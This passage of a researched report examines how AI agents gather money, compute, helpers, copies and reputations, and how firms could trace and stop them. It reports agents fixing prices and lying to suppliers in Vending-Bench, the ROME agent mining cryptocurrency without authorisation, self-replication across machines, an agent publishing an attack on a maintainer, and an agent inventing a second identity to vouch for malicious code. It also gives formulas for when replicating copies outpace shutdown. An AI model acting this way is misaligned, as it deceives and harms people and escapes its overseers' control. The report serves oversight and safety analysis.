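Anthropic's Claude Duet combines these controls in one product. If a small business owner asks Duet to order whiteboard markers, it finds them and asks the owner to approve the purchase. Once the owner agrees, Duet pays with a virtual card from Link, the digital wallet from payments company Stripe, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic adds Stripe Link and MCP to Claude Duet*. The card hides the owner's real payment details, and Duet can also pay through Shopify's Shop Pay, IBTimes Australia reports.

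Approving the markers doesn't authorise the next purchase. Help Net Security's *Anthropic details what stops Claude Duet from going rogue* (2026) sets out the rules as of October:

- Payments and the creation of new accounts need approval every time, including when a background routine requests them.
- Duet may not move money between bank accounts, even if the user approves.
- An automated check, separate from the model doing the work, assesses whether each action matches what the user wants.

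Duet therefore has no permitted way to build up a cash reserve of its own. If the invoice agent had to follow the rule on new accounts, a person would decide how many it could open, but the accounts would still outlast their tasks. Many approved purchases would also outlast their tasks. For example, a person could approve a year's rent on a server that the agent needs for an afternoon.

The protection also depends on people reading the requests. Anthropic calls approval fatigue "a serious issue", since people who see too many requests learn to approve them without reading. An owner who approves everything has in practice given the agent standing permission to spend.

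Duet can affect its owner's finances without holding or spending money. Through Stripe, users can have it send invoices, change prices and issue refunds, so an error could reduce the firm's income.

### A simulated year of business

The best-known measure of how well AI agents accumulate money is *Vending-Bench 2*, from Andon Labs, a company that tests agents by having them run businesses. An agent starts with $500 and has one simulated year to run a vending machine in San Francisco. It searches for suppliers, negotiates by email, stocks the machine, sets prices and pays a fee of $2 a day. Its score is its bank balance at the end. The test stops early if the agent fails to pay the fee for more than ten days in a row, so an agent that sold nothing would run out of money after 250 days and its test would end on day 261.

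Early agents often failed because they lost track of what was happening. In the original *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), one agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet couldn't get its goods into the vending machine. It looked for a support team that didn't exist, then announced by email that the business had closed. The business was still open, so the daily fees continued, and the agent sent an urgent complaint about unauthorised charges.

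Newer models earn much more. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra led the rankings with an average final balance of $15,515, about a quarter of the $63,000 that Andon Labs estimates a strong human strategy could earn, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*.

Different failures now limit the agents' balances. Suppliers in the second version can cheat or go bankrupt, and GPT-5.1 once paid a supplier before receiving the details of its order, then found that the supplier had gone out of business. Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits* adds that the same model paid $2.40 for a can of soda. Claude Fable 5.2 was instead too suspicious. According to the Chinese outlet 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), it recognised the test, remembered details from the paper about it and treated a supplier's bankruptcy as a trap. It placed only small orders,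 missed out on wholesale prices and came twelfth. A low score may therefore reflect suspicion of the test as well as a lack of business skill.

A high score may not require a language model either. *AutoVend* (2026) tested five agents on a network of machines supplied from a shared warehouse, where every restocking trip costs money. Four of the five did worse than a program that managed stock by fixed rules.

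Vending-Bench measures accumulation within one very long task. A run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages, and the agent has notes and reminders to help it keep going, but the money is gone when the simulated year ends. The results show that some agents can build up a balance when the harness lets them keep it, but they don't show an agent carrying money from one task to another.

### Influence that the bank balance leaves out

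Some agents in these tests also tried to gain power over other businesses. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that when several agents ran competing vending machines, Claude Fable 5 planned to turn a competitor into a wholesale customer, "locking him into a dependent relationship where I control the supply chain". A dependent competitor would be useful to the agent long before it made the agent any money.

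Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 proposed or joined price-fixing agreements in all six of its competitive games. Its successor, Opus 5.5, considered and rejected collusion about thirty times but still deceived suppliers. In one run it cut the prices it had really paid by about 21% and told a new supplier that its previous one had charged those lower prices. Grok 4.7 wrote in its notes that it would hide duplicate shipments, and the policy could keep affecting its decisions for the rest of the year.

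Under the agents' instructions, only the final bank balance counted, so this behaviour is weak evidence that they wanted power for themselves. But it shows that an agent with an ordinary commercial goal may try to acquire influence as well as money.

### Anthropic's office shop

In Project Vend, Claude ran a real shop in Anthropic's office with help from Andon Labs. The first phase lasted about a month in spring 2025, and by Anthropic's account, the shop's net worth fell from about $1,000 to under $800. Claude sold metal cubes for less than it paid for them, and for a time told customers to send payments to an account that didn't exist. IntuitionLabs' *Andon Labs' Project Vend* (2026) attributes the losses to mistakes and to discounts that customers could exploit.

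The second phase went better. Anthropic introduced a newer model, revised instructions, more tools and new roles at once, so the results can't show which change helped most.

In a related test in December 2025, Anthropic and the *Wall Street Journal* put one agent in charge of a kiosk at the newspaper's offices and made another its chief executive. The business started with $1,000, bought a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, and ended in what Futurism calls financial ruin.

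A bank account retains money almost perfectly (*r* is close to 1), but an agent that loses money on every sale still won't accumulate any, because *a* in the formula is negative. Real customers are also harder to deal with than a simulation, because they can talk an agent into giving things away. These shops ran on models that are now several generations old, so their results are weak evidence of what current models would earn.

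### Agents that pay for their own computing

An agent can pay for itself if it earns more than its model, its computer and its other expenses cost. Andon Labs publishes what it costs to run some models for a simulated year, which allows a rough calculation:

| Model | Final balance | Cost of the model | Gain after the $500 start and model cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | $810 | $14,205 |
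| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | $104 | $13,824 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | $476 | $8,259 |

If these sales were real, each business could pay for its model many times over, and Sol would be almost as profitable as Astra despite its lower balance. But the customers are simulated, and the businesses don't have to pay anyone to fill the machine. Project Vend suggests that a lot can go wrong with real customers.

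Conway's Automaton, which the developer Sigil Wen announced in February 2026, is open-source software that gives an agent a cryptocurrency wallet and is designed to make it cover its own costs. A person can provide the initial money, and the agent then pays for its model and server from the wallet. When the balance falls, the agent switches to cheaper computing, and when it can no longer pay, it stops running. Wen promoted Automaton as an AI that earns its own existence and can copy itself.

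The public code shows how an agent can hold a wallet and pay bills from it, but not whether any agent has earned more than it spent. Checking that would require a wallet's payment history, with customer income separated from deposits by the owner or curious supporters. Without that separation, an agent that survived for six months on its owner's deposits could be mistaken for one that supported itself. Cryptocurrency payments are often public, but it's usually unclear from the record who sent them or why.

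Even a profitable agent of this kind would depend on its suppliers. The company that rents it a server can switch the server off, and the company that provides its model can refuse to serve it. The agent's wallet would be unaffected in either case, but the agent would need another supplier before it could use the money.

### Cryptocurrency mining during ROME's training

An agent can also use computers that somebody else has paid for. *Let It Flow* (2025), the paper that introduced Alibaba's ROME model, describes a case from training. Alibaba Cloud's firewall raised alerts about the training servers, including some for traffic that looked like cryptocurrency mining. The team first suspected a configuration error or an outside intruder. The alerts recurred at irregular intervals over several runs, so the team compared their times with the training records and found that they matched the agent's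 own actions.

The agent diverted graphics processors from training to mining cryptocurrency and connected to an outside machine without authorisation, though its tasks required neither. The paper treats this as a side effect of training an agent to use tools freely, but the evidence doesn't establish why the agent did it, and outsiders have only the team's account.

The paper documents an agent's use of computing power, which belonged to Alibaba throughout and which the agent lost when a run ended. It reports no earnings and no wallet that a later run could spend from, although the case is often described as an AI making money for itself. Any coins could have outlasted the run if they had reached a wallet and a copy of its key had survived outside the training environment, but the paper doesn't show that this happened.

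The behaviour did recur. Training may have made it more likely by changing the model's weights, or similar tasks may have prompted it independently each time. Either way, an agent can repeatedly take resources without keeping any of them.

### Hiring people through RentAHuman

An agent with money can also pay for work it can't do itself. RentAHuman, a website that opened in February 2026, lets AI agents hire people for tasks, called bounties. An agent can post a bounty, look for workers and pay through escrow, which holds the money until the work is complete.

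Mehta and Deshkumar (2026), in *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, collected the 303 bounties that were publicly visible on 20 February. The site labels each poster's account according to how it connects:

| Channel | Bounties | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Website | 204 | 67.3% |
| API key | 52 | 17.2% |
| Model Context Protocol | 47 | 15.5% |

Software posted 99 bounties (32.7 per cent) through the last two channels, which Mehta and Deshkumar call programmatic. This doesn't prove that an agent decided to post any of them. A person can use an API key in a simple script, or tell an assistant exactly what to post and approve the result. The true share posted by software could also be higher, because an agent that operates a web browser looks like a person using the website.

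The timing of the posts also suggests automation. The median gap was 4 minutes between programmatic posts and about 34 minutes between posts made through the website. One account posted 20 bounties with a median gap of 28 seconds. Some posters asked for results to be sent to an address on their own computer, which suggests that a program was waiting to receive them. But a person who wrote 20 bounties in advance and had a script post them would leave much the same pattern.

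Names and labels are even less useful for identifying bounties posted by AI agents. An account called "Clawdia" requested delivery of an item to a particular person in Barcelona at an exact time, and another account offered $90 for the design of a robot body. Anyone can choose a name that sounds like an AI. The site's poster-type field was set to "human" for 300 of the 303 bounties, including all 99 posted through programmatic channels.

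A later study, *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings* (YeckehZaare, 2026), had the same difficulty. It examined 779 paid tasks advertised on 31 May, all but one of them on RentAHuman. Labels on 72 tasks (9 per cent) named an agent or bot as the requester, and these tasks came from only 20 displayed names. The labels can't show who designed a task, supervised it or benefited from it. The percentage is lower than in February, but this doesn't show that agents were leaving the site, since the February figure was based on channels rather than labels.

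Both studies looked at job advertisements, and many of the jobs may never have been done. By the time YeckehZaare collected the listings, 404 of the 779 had been withdrawn. A researcher on the February study applied for a small job and followed an Instagram page as instructed, but was never accepted or paid.

Hiring people can still produce something that outlasts a single task. In February, eight bounties asked workers to create accounts in bulk on services such as Gmail, and those accounts could remain usable long after the work ended. In May, 19 per cent of listings asked for work, availability or evidence on separate occasions, so the arrangement itself might continue beyond one task. Public listings don't include the agent's instructions, the record of its actions or any approvals its principal gave, all of which an investigator would need to determine whether the agent made such an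 arrangement alone.

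## Agents that set up other agents

The invoice agent can also get help by starting another agent instead of paying a person. Zhu and Cai include scheduling another agent among the actions a model's output can now trigger. Most of these helpers do a small job and then stop running. But if an agent starts something that can run without it, destroying the first agent's computing environment no longer ends the work.

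### What a helper inherits

Suppose the invoice agent starts a helper to chase a missing purchase order. The harness gives the helper a fresh context with the invoice agent's instructions, perhaps "Ask the supplier for order 4417 and keep asking until it arrives". If the firm has told the invoice agent never to promise a payment date, the helper's context won't include that rule unless the invoice agent repeats it or the harness adds it to every context.

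This handover can fail in many ways. Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, had one agent break into a test machine and then start a sub-agent to copy files onto it. With the model Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, the first agent gained full control of the machine in 64 per cent of the runs it did not refuse, but the sub-agent found the files it was meant to copy in only 26 per cent.

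The helper also needs access to the mailbox, and the simplest way to provide it is to share the invoice agent's login. Both agents then use the same account, so the email provider's records can't show which one sent a message. Shkolnikov argues that holding a user's credential doesn't prove that the user authorised a particular action. He wants an agent's credentials to carry only the authority delegated to that agent, which for this helper might be permission to email one supplier.

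Budgets can grow by accident. If the helpers spend from the invoice agent's limit of £50 a week, the total stays within £50 however many helpers there are. If the harness gives every new agent its own £50 limit, the invoice agent and ten helpers can spend £550 a week, even though nobody has raised a limit.

The firm is the helper's principal, because all the helper's authority comes from the firm. But the records may instead name the clerk who approved the mailbox login, the invoice agent, or nobody. Common technical standards don't solve this. Zhu and Cai concluded that the Model Context Protocol and Agent2Agent, a protocol for passing tasks between agents, make systems easier to connect but "do not establish trustworthy delegation".

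### Stopping only the parent

On Wednesday, a clerk notices a strange message to a supplier and stops the invoice agent. The effect on anything it has started depends on where that thing runs:

| What the agent started | Where it runs | After the parent stops | What ends it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A helper for the current task | The parent's environment | It stops too | Teardown |
| A scheduled run | Nowhere until the platform starts it | It begins at the scheduled time | Somebody deletes the schedule |
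| A deployed service | Its own server | It keeps running | Somebody shuts it down or stops paying for the server |
| A copy of the model | Another machine, perhaps someone else's | It keeps running | Somebody finds and disables it |

The first row applies only if the helper shares the parent's environment. A helper with its own environment can outlast the parent unless the harness tracks both and stops them together.

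Scheduled runs are easy to miss because they don't appear in a list of running agents until they start. Suppose the supplier told the invoice agent that the order would take a few days, so the agent scheduled a check of the supplier's website every morning. If the clerk looks at the list in the evening, it is empty, but the next morning the platform starts an agent with the same instructions and login. The checks continue after the order arrives unless deleting the schedule was part of the job.

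A scheduled successor is more useful for an agent to leave behind than a stored password alone, because the schedule combines the password with instructions for using it and a future run that will follow those instructions.

### Tests of self-replication

Copying the model itself is harder. *SOCK* (2025), a set of tests for this ability, defines self-replication as creating a separate, running copy with equivalent functionality on a device the agent can reach. Eight models succeeded in 26 of 40 combinations of model and task (65 per cent). The definition covers copying a file on the same machine as well as the much harder task of copying to another machine, so the overall rate is a poor measure of the ability to spread.

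RepliBench, which the UK government's AI Security Institute introduced in 2025, breaks self-replication into parts: obtaining resources, obtaining the model's weights, installing them on new machines and keeping them running there. According to Air and colleagues, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts on 15 of the 20 families of tasks. That standard is generous, because an agent that succeeds on only 7 per cent of attempts would just meet it.

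The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, tracks 11 of the 20 evaluations over time. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5 per cent of the time, and by summer 2025 two models exceeded 60 per cent. The tasks were simplified versions of real ones, such as buying computing power from a cloud company or passing the identity checks needed to open a financial account. Models did best at obtaining money and computing power, but struggled to install themselves on new machines and keep their access.

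The institute judged that models were "currently unlikely to succeed in real-world conditions", where an agent would have to complete several steps in order without anyone noticing. An agent that does well on separate steps may still fail to complete the whole sequence. With a 60 per cent chance of success at each of four independent stages, it would complete all four only 13 per cent of the time.

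Air and colleagues, from the AI safety group Palisade Research, tested the whole sequence in May 2026. They used a single prompt to instruct an agent to break into a second machine on an isolated network and install a working model and its harness there. Each target had one flaw that was deliberately easy to exploit, and no further defences. A run succeeded if the new copy answered a request.

| Model | Runs | Refusals | Successes | Rate without refusals | Rate in all runs |
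|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 36 | 0 | 2 | 6% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 40 | 4 | 29 | 81% | 73% |
| GPT-5 | 50 | 3 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 82 | 46 | 12 | 33% | 15% |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 124 | 77 | 9 | 19% | 7% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 59 | 11 | 16 | 33% | 27% |

Air and colleagues exclude refusals from their headline rates, which makes sense for measuring ability but removes more than half of GPT-5.4's runs. Only the Qwen models copied themselves. The weights of Claude and GPT models stay on their developers' servers, so agents built on them installed a copy of Qwen3.5-122B-A10B instead, and Claude's figure of 81 per cent refers to those copies.

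The team then tested whether a copy could copy itself again. They gave one prompt to an agent built on Qwen3.6-27B and running on a rented machine in Canada. It broke into a machine in the United States, installed itself there and passed on the original prompt. The new copy did the same to a machine in Finland, and the next copy to one in India. The chain took 2 hours and 41 minutes with no human help, and the researchers stopped it there. In a separate series with the larger Qwen model, the success rate fell from 19 per cent for the first copy to 9 per cent for the second and 6 per cent for the third, though each stage had a different target.

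### Whether agents would copy themselves unasked

All these agents had instructions to replicate. The institute reported no evidence so far of models trying to do so spontaneously. But Air and colleagues mention work by Meinke and colleagues in which models sometimes tried to copy their weights to an outside server after learning they would be replaced.

*Dive into the Agent Matrix* (2025) tested more than 20 agents under realistic operating pressures and measured how often and how far their replication got out of control. More than half of the models attempted to replicate when they had access to a cluster of machines, according to Air and colleagues. The study also found that a model's success rate at replication was a poor guide to this risk, since a model skilled at copying itself may rarely try, while a less able one may create copies that nobody needs. These findings are compatible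 with the institute's if "spontaneously" means without pressure from the situation, but they mean its reassurance covers fewer situations.

### From test networks to the internet

Jamieson O'Reilly, a security specialist who was not involved in the Palisade study, compared its test environments to "soft jelly". He told The Guardian that even moderate monitoring on a company network could make the results look much less alarming, according to Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine*. Sending 100 gigabytes across a network for every new copy would also be very noticeable. Palisade's director, Jeffrey Ladish, thinks the world is rapidly approaching a point where nobody could shut down a rogue AI.

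O'Reilly's point about size applies less to small models. Qwen3.6-27B matched GPT-5.4's success rate while running on a single graphics processor. In October 2026, Anthropic reported experiments on even cheaper hardware. It ran a small Google model, Gemma4-26B-A4B, across 15 off-brand Android TV boxes and found that models could replicate on a simplified test network, according to The Indian Express' *AI could ‘self-replicate’ and hijack internet, warns Anthropic*.

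Models with fewer than 30 billion weights could do many of the separate steps of self-replication but struggled with the full sequence. The Straits Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres* reports that the open model GLM-5.2 and stronger models completed the sequence in tests that left out some security steps. Anthropic predicted that small models would be able to replicate autonomously by the end of 2026 if they kept improving at their historical rate. It expected such systems to spread slowly and rely on poorly secured devices.

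Some experts replied that models were too big to move around efficiently and couldn't gather enough computing power to operate independently. Others accused Anthropic of "vendor exaggeration". The 2026 experiments weaken one part of the institute's assessment, because agents can now install a model on a new machine fairly often if the machine is easy to break into. They don't overturn its judgment about real conditions, since no agent in these tests had to avoid an alert defender.

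Developers have meanwhile given replication less weight in their policies. Air and colleagues note that Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which ties safeguards to a model's abilities, once listed autonomous replication as a trigger for stronger safeguards. The 2026 version dropped it from the thresholds for those safeguards. OpenAI moved replication to a research category, so it no longer determines whether a model can be released.

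### How a group of copies could grow

The retention formula assumes that an agent gains a fixed amount in each task. Agents that can start other agents increase in proportion to their number. If each one starts *b* new agents in a round, and a fraction *r* of all of them survives to the next round, then

N(n + 1) = r(1 + b)N(n).

The number of agents grows whenever r(1 + b) is greater than 1, so a retention rate below 1 no longer guarantees a limit. Suppose each of the invoice agent's helpers started one more every week. If the harness stopped half of them each Friday, their number would stay level. If it stopped only 40 per cent, a single helper would lead to about 13,100 after a year.

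METR described a threat of this kind in 2024 under the name "rogue replication", in which autonomous agents acquire resources and evade shutdown. The formula shows how those two requirements depend on each other. If a copy earns *e* a month and a suitable machine costs *c*, its income pays for e/c machines, including its own. The group grows only if

r × e > c.

If each copy earns $1,500 on a machine costing $1,000, the group still shrinks when cloud companies shut down 40 per cent of the copies each month, because 0.6 × $1,500 is $900, which is less than the cost of a machine. Higher earnings would allow the group to survive more shutdowns, but earning money also brings copies into contact with customers and payment companies that may report them.

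Copies on hijacked machines pay no rent, so their growth depends on how often they break into new machines and how often the owners remove them. If each copy made one attempt per round and 6 per cent of attempts succeeded, removing about 6 per cent of the copies each round would stop the growth. If 81 per cent succeeded, the owners would have to remove about 45 per cent. These success rates come from tests on easy targets, which would become scarcer as a real group of copies spread.

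No figure is available for *r*. Palisade counted a run as a success once a copy answered a request, so its results don't show how long the copy would have lasted. The institute's finding that models struggled to keep their access suggests that survival was a weak point in 2025. Vermes reports in *Top AI Models Showing Disturbing Behavior as They Become More Advanced* that METR, in a 2026 study, expected rogue deployments to become substantially more robust within months.

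### Shutting down a lineage

An agent and everything descended from it form a lineage. Shkolnikov points out that stopping one instance may not stop the rest of the process, just as a distributed computer system can keep running without any particular machine. He lists this among the risks his experiments did not test. Palisade's chain gives the idea some support, because switching off the machine in Canada at the end would have left working copies in three other countries, each with its own weights and able to run without the machine that created it.

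To stop a whole lineage, somebody has to know who belongs to it. Shkolnikov proposes a record that links each action to the user's original delegation, the agent that chose the action, the tool or credential it used and the resulting change in the world. For the invoice agent's descendants, the firm would also need to record:

- which agent started each new one, and when;
- where it runs;
- which credentials and budget it received;
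- what is supposed to end it.

With these records, the clerk could trace a daily website check to the helper that scheduled it, and the helper to the invoice agent. The clerk should block the creation of new agents before stopping the existing ones, or a helper might start another while the clerk works through the list.

The harness or platform has to create the record, because an agent might leave out a helper by accident or on purpose. Shkolnikov also wants to prevent agents from issuing their own credentials, enlarging their permissions or erasing the history of their actions. A platform could refuse to give any new agent access until it had recorded the agent's parent.

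None of this works for a copy on a stranger's machine. If the copy is only a harness that calls a model elsewhere, the company running that model can refuse to serve it, but a copy with its own weights doesn't depend on such a company. Zhengxiong Li, a computer scientist at the University of Colorado Denver, says in Hindustan Times' *Claude maker Anthropic warns AI models can replicate themselves by 2026 end* that a system running on many devices without a central service may have no single place where anyone can shut it down. Each device's owner would have to find and remove the copy.

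For an ordinary firm, forgotten schedules and services are a more immediate concern than copied weights, but these evaluations don't measure how often deployed agents leave such things running. In the July incident involving Hugging Face, some agents arranged for messages to be sent after they had stopped, though they were taking part in a test of hacking ability. A firm could collect better evidence by listing every schedule, service and agent that its agents create during each task, then checking a month later which are still active and whether anyone asked for them to continue.

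## Public AI personas with followers and reputations

Suppliers see an email address, not the models or schedules the firm runs, and they trust that address because of the messages they have received from it. If the firm replaced the model behind the invoice agent over a weekend, suppliers would probably still accept the agent's corrections on Monday, although the new model had never written to them.

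### A name that outlasts its model

A persona is the name, manner and history that an agent presents to other people. Email providers and social networks check an account's password or token but not which model is writing, so any model whose harness holds the login can post under the persona's name. If the harness also supplies the earlier messages and a description of the persona's character, a new model may sound much like the one it replaced.

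| What changes | What suppliers notice | What happens to their trust |
|---|---|---|
| The firm replaces the model | Perhaps a slightly different style | The new model benefits from it until it makes mistakes |
| The firm deletes the notes | The agent forgets past agreements | It falls as the lapses add up |
| Somebody steals the password | Nothing at first | The thief can use it |
| The provider closes the account | Their messages bounce | It remains, but the agent can't easily use it from a new address |

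Suppliers cooperate with the invoice agent and believe its figures because of its reputation. A persona with social media followers also has their attention, and some of them may send it money. An agent can use its reputation without reducing it, since a supplier who accepts one accurate correction will more readily accept the next.

The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* describes an agent called MJ Rathbun, which contributed code to scientific software. The agent ran on OpenClaw and had its own accounts, a blog and a text file describing its character. The file included a reminder that the model started each session fresh and that its files were "how you persist". The agent's anonymous operator switched between models from several companies so that no single company could see everything the agent did, but other programmers still saw one contributor.

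### Truth Terminal

Truth Terminal, a bot that posts on the social network X, is the best-known persona to attract money. The researcher Andy Ayrey built it on an open Llama model and trained it on conversations with a modified version of Claude Opus, according to CIP's *Andy Ayrey on Truth Terminal, Agentic AI, and Data Commons*.

In July 2024 the investor Marc Andreessen gave the bot just over $50,000 in bitcoin. The Daily Dot reported that by October it had 63,400 followers and a wallet worth nearly half a million dollars, most of it from people who traded memecoins, cryptocurrencies based on internet jokes. The bot had endorsed one of these, GOAT, and about a week later all the GOAT coins in existence were worth just under $300 million. The bot's own wallet held a little over $500,000, according to Blockworks, though its tokens were later worth more than $1 million.

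People did much of the work. Ayrey says he selects among the branches of text the model generates and steers towards the novel ones. Someone else, whose identity is unknown, created GOAT. The Argentine outlet MDZ reports in *Un meme, una inteligencia artificial millonaria y la nueva religión de internet* that when Andreessen asked where to send his bitcoin, the bot made up an address. Ayrey had to create a real wallet and correct the post, or the money would have been lost.

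Ayrey later set up a foundation and treasury for the bot, with the power to hire staff and buy graphics processors. According to CryptoRank, he wanted it to become a "sovereign, independent entity" in 2025, but a review had found that he was legally responsible for its wallet and intellectual property. The bot was also once the largest holder of another memecoin, Fartcoin. Vasileva reports in *Truth Terminal AI agent liquidated FARTCOIN holdings via OTC deal* that Ayrey sold most of those coins privately to avoid crashing the price and kept more than $7.4 million worth. Jakobson writes in *Truth Terminal Founder Sells its Fartcoin Holdings to Secure AI’s Future* that he sold them on condition that the buyer hold them responsibly.

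MDZ claims that the bot has earned $66 million and cannot spend any of it. The claim about spending can't be right as stated, because the same article describes the bot paying Ayrey $1,000 for access to an image generator. The $66 million figure is hard to check because what memecoins are worth depends heavily on the day and on whether anyone would buy so many at once.

### The AI Village's two fundraisers

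The AI Village, run by AI Digest, gives several agents their own computers and streams what they do. In its first season, in 2025, four agents worked for about two hours a day for 30 days to raise money for a charity of their choice, according to AI Digest's *Season 1 Recap*. They set up fundraising pages and a Twitter account and posted on a forum. The campaign continued even as AI Digest replaced three of the four models.

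*Last Chance to Make a Difference!*, a post from the final day, reports that the agents had raised $1,481 from 17 supporters for Helen Keller International and $503 from 9 for the Malaria Consortium. The total of $1,984 was 28 per cent of their goal.

A year later, the project still had its name and public record, but more capable agents raised only $510, this time for Doctors Without Borders. Tekofsky, in *More capable AI, less money raised*, attributes the fall mainly to a loss of human interest. Viewers were the main source of donations in 2025, when they could also join the agents' chat and help them. In 2026, only agents could use the chat, and an AI fundraiser was no longer much of a novelty.

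One of the new agents also misread that record. Posting as gemini-3-1-pro, it wrote in *We Need ~$2,000 to Beat Last Year's AI Village Record!* that it had thought the total to beat was $232, because it had seen only one of the previous year's pages. It published a correction after someone pointed out the error. A public history helps a later agent only if the agent can find all of it. The donations went to the charities, so the agents carried over accounts and a history but no money.

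### Who was posting on Moltbook

Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, became famous at the start of 2026 and advertised 1.5 million registered agents. Researchers at Wiz found a key in the site's public code that gave access to its whole database. The database listed only 17,000 human owners, an average of about 88 agents each, according to *Hacking Moltbook*. The agents may have been distributed very unevenly, because the site didn't limit registrations and one person with a simple program could have created a large share of the accounts.

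Many of the "agents" may not have been agents. People could post under an agent's name by sending the site an ordinary web request, and Fortune (2026) reported that nothing distinguished real AI from scripts. An early Tsinghua University study, cited by The Shamblog, estimated that 54 per cent of activity came from people pretending to be bots. It's unclear how many of those people wrote the posts themselves and how many told an agent what to write.

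The database also exposed the tokens that agents used to prove their identity. Anyone with an agent's token could edit or delete its posts or publish new ones in its name, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Lessons from Moltbook*. An intruder could therefore take over a popular account and gain its followers and reputation without having posted anything.

### The attack on a matplotlib maintainer

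In February 2026, the AI agent MJ Rathbun submitted a small performance improvement to matplotlib, a widely used Python charting library. Willison (2026) notes that the change answered a request labelled "Good first issue". Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, rejected it. The agent then published a 1,100-word blog post attacking him and accusing him of "gatekeeping", and linked to the post from the discussion of its code. It later published an apology.

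Shambaugh, who writes The Shamblog, investigated how much of the agent's behavior a person had directed. The agent was active on GitHub, the site where programmers share code, day and night for 59 hours, and the attack came 8 hours in. The operator later came forward and denied ordering the post or reading it beforehand. By the operator's account, they supervised the agent with replies of five to ten words, such as "you respond, dont ask me". The character file, which the agent was allowed to edit, called it a "scientific programming God" and told it not to stand down. The operator did not know when the instruction not to stand down had appeared.

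Shambaugh, who was the target of the attack, estimates a 75 per cent chance that the agent acted without direction, a 20 per cent chance that the operator ordered or approved the attack, and a 5 per cent chance that a person wrote it while pretending to be an AI. The operator is anonymous, and no outsider has seen records of the agent's activity beyond what it did on GitHub.

The attack did little for the agent's reputation. Shambaugh spent hours that day drafting his own account and believes it has kept the damage small so far. But the agent's name became well known, and within two hours of the story spreading on the forum Hacker News, somebody had created a cryptocurrency called RATHBUN. Shambaugh suspects it was created by opportunists with no connection to the operator, which would mean that strangers were the first to try to make money from the agent's fame.

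The operator kept the agent running for six days after the attack. Shambaugh asked for the agent to be shut down and for GitHub to preserve its account as a public record. The account later went quiet. Programmers had come to distrust the agent's name, but the operator could start again under a different one.

### Identities invented for one task

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested seven models on cybersecurity challenges. The models had internet access, and some of the developers' safety filters were switched off. In 10 of 122 runs, agents acted against real people and organisations outside the test, according to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026). AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by agents built on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by an agent built on GPT-5.6 Sol.

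In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent searched GitHub for words related to its challenge and found a real project that it seems to have mistaken for part of the test. It proposed a change containing malicious code. Sinan Can Demir, a computer science student looking for projects to contribute to, saw the code and posted a warning. The agent replied from its account, miraholt31, that the change was harmless. It then created a second account under the name Lena Brandt, supposedly an engineer in Germany, and used it to claim that she had checked the code and found nothing wrong.

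Willison, citing AISI's technical report, shows that the agent planned to post Brandt's comment a few minutes after its own so that it would look independent, and that miraholt31 thanked her for the "independent verification". Demir thought both accounts were people. He told Reuters, in an article republished by Carrier Management (2026), that the replies made him wonder whether he was accusing someone wrongly. He stood by his warning after checking the code with the Claude chatbot, and the project's creator rejected the change.

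These identities had almost no history. Their credibility came from technical detail and from seeming to belong to two people. Even the best-established single account can't give a second opinion on its own work. An agent also loses very little by abandoning an invented identity. When people challenged the malicious change, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered continuing under a new name.

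A reputation built over months gives its holder more to lose. In the earlier example, the invoice agent's suppliers kept 98 per cent of their trust from week to week, so their trust levelled off at 49 weeks' worth. If the agent began to deceive them, with a 5 per cent chance each week of being exposed and losing all of that trust, average weekly retention would fall to 0.98 × 0.95, or 0.931, and average trust would level off at about 13.5 weeks' worth. These rates are invented, but an agent or operator who relied on that trust would have a strong reason to avoid the risk.

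A reputation gives an AI persona no reason to behave well if nobody depends on its name. On The Shamblog, Shambaugh contrasts the agent MJ Rathbun with the news site Ars Technica, which apologised after publishing AI-generated quotations attributed to him. Readers knew whom to blame, and the site wanted to keep their trust. Shambaugh argues that an agent that people can edit, copy and discard doesn't respond to this pressure, and he wants rules that make agents traceable to their operators.

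Even invented identities can carry over from one agent to later ones. One of AISI's agents left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, along with instructions for reusing accounts it had created. Later agents found the accounts and used them. GitHub suspended the fake personas, so they had little time to build a reputation.

AISI cautions that these events were few and happened in unusual conditions, and that it can't yet tell how far the agent understood it was dealing with real people. Some of the prompts mistakenly led agents to believe they could not solve the challenge by permitted means. But AISI did not tell the agents to deceive anyone, and some behaved this way even when they had what they needed to solve the challenge as intended.

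### Whether a lasting persona earns more trust

None of these cases compares a persistent persona with an anonymous assistant doing the same work, so they give only indirect evidence about which of the two people trust more. Ayrey says Truth Terminal's humour and memorability persuaded him to act on its behalf, but he made the bot and benefits from interest in it, so he is a poor guide to how most people would react. The AI Village brought in about a quarter as much money in a second year under the same name, which suggests that the appeal of familiarity can also fade.

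Demir's experience suggests that people may give some trust to an unfamiliar account if they think a person is behind it. *AI Has Learned to Panhandle* (Tangermann, 2026) describes other agents that appeal to strangers' pity, begging for $20 and saying they will be shut down without it. Some pretend to be children. An agent doesn't need a reputation to make such an appeal, but it loses any chance of building one if the platform removes its account.

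A researcher could test the effect of persistence by giving two groups of people the same model for several months. One group would use it under a fixed name with a memory of past conversations, and the other would use it as an unnamed assistant that starts afresh each time. Both assistants would then give the same wrong advice, and the researcher would record how many people in each group checked it. Replacing the model behind the fixed name halfway through would show whether people's trust carried over to the new model.

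### How much of this is the agents' doing

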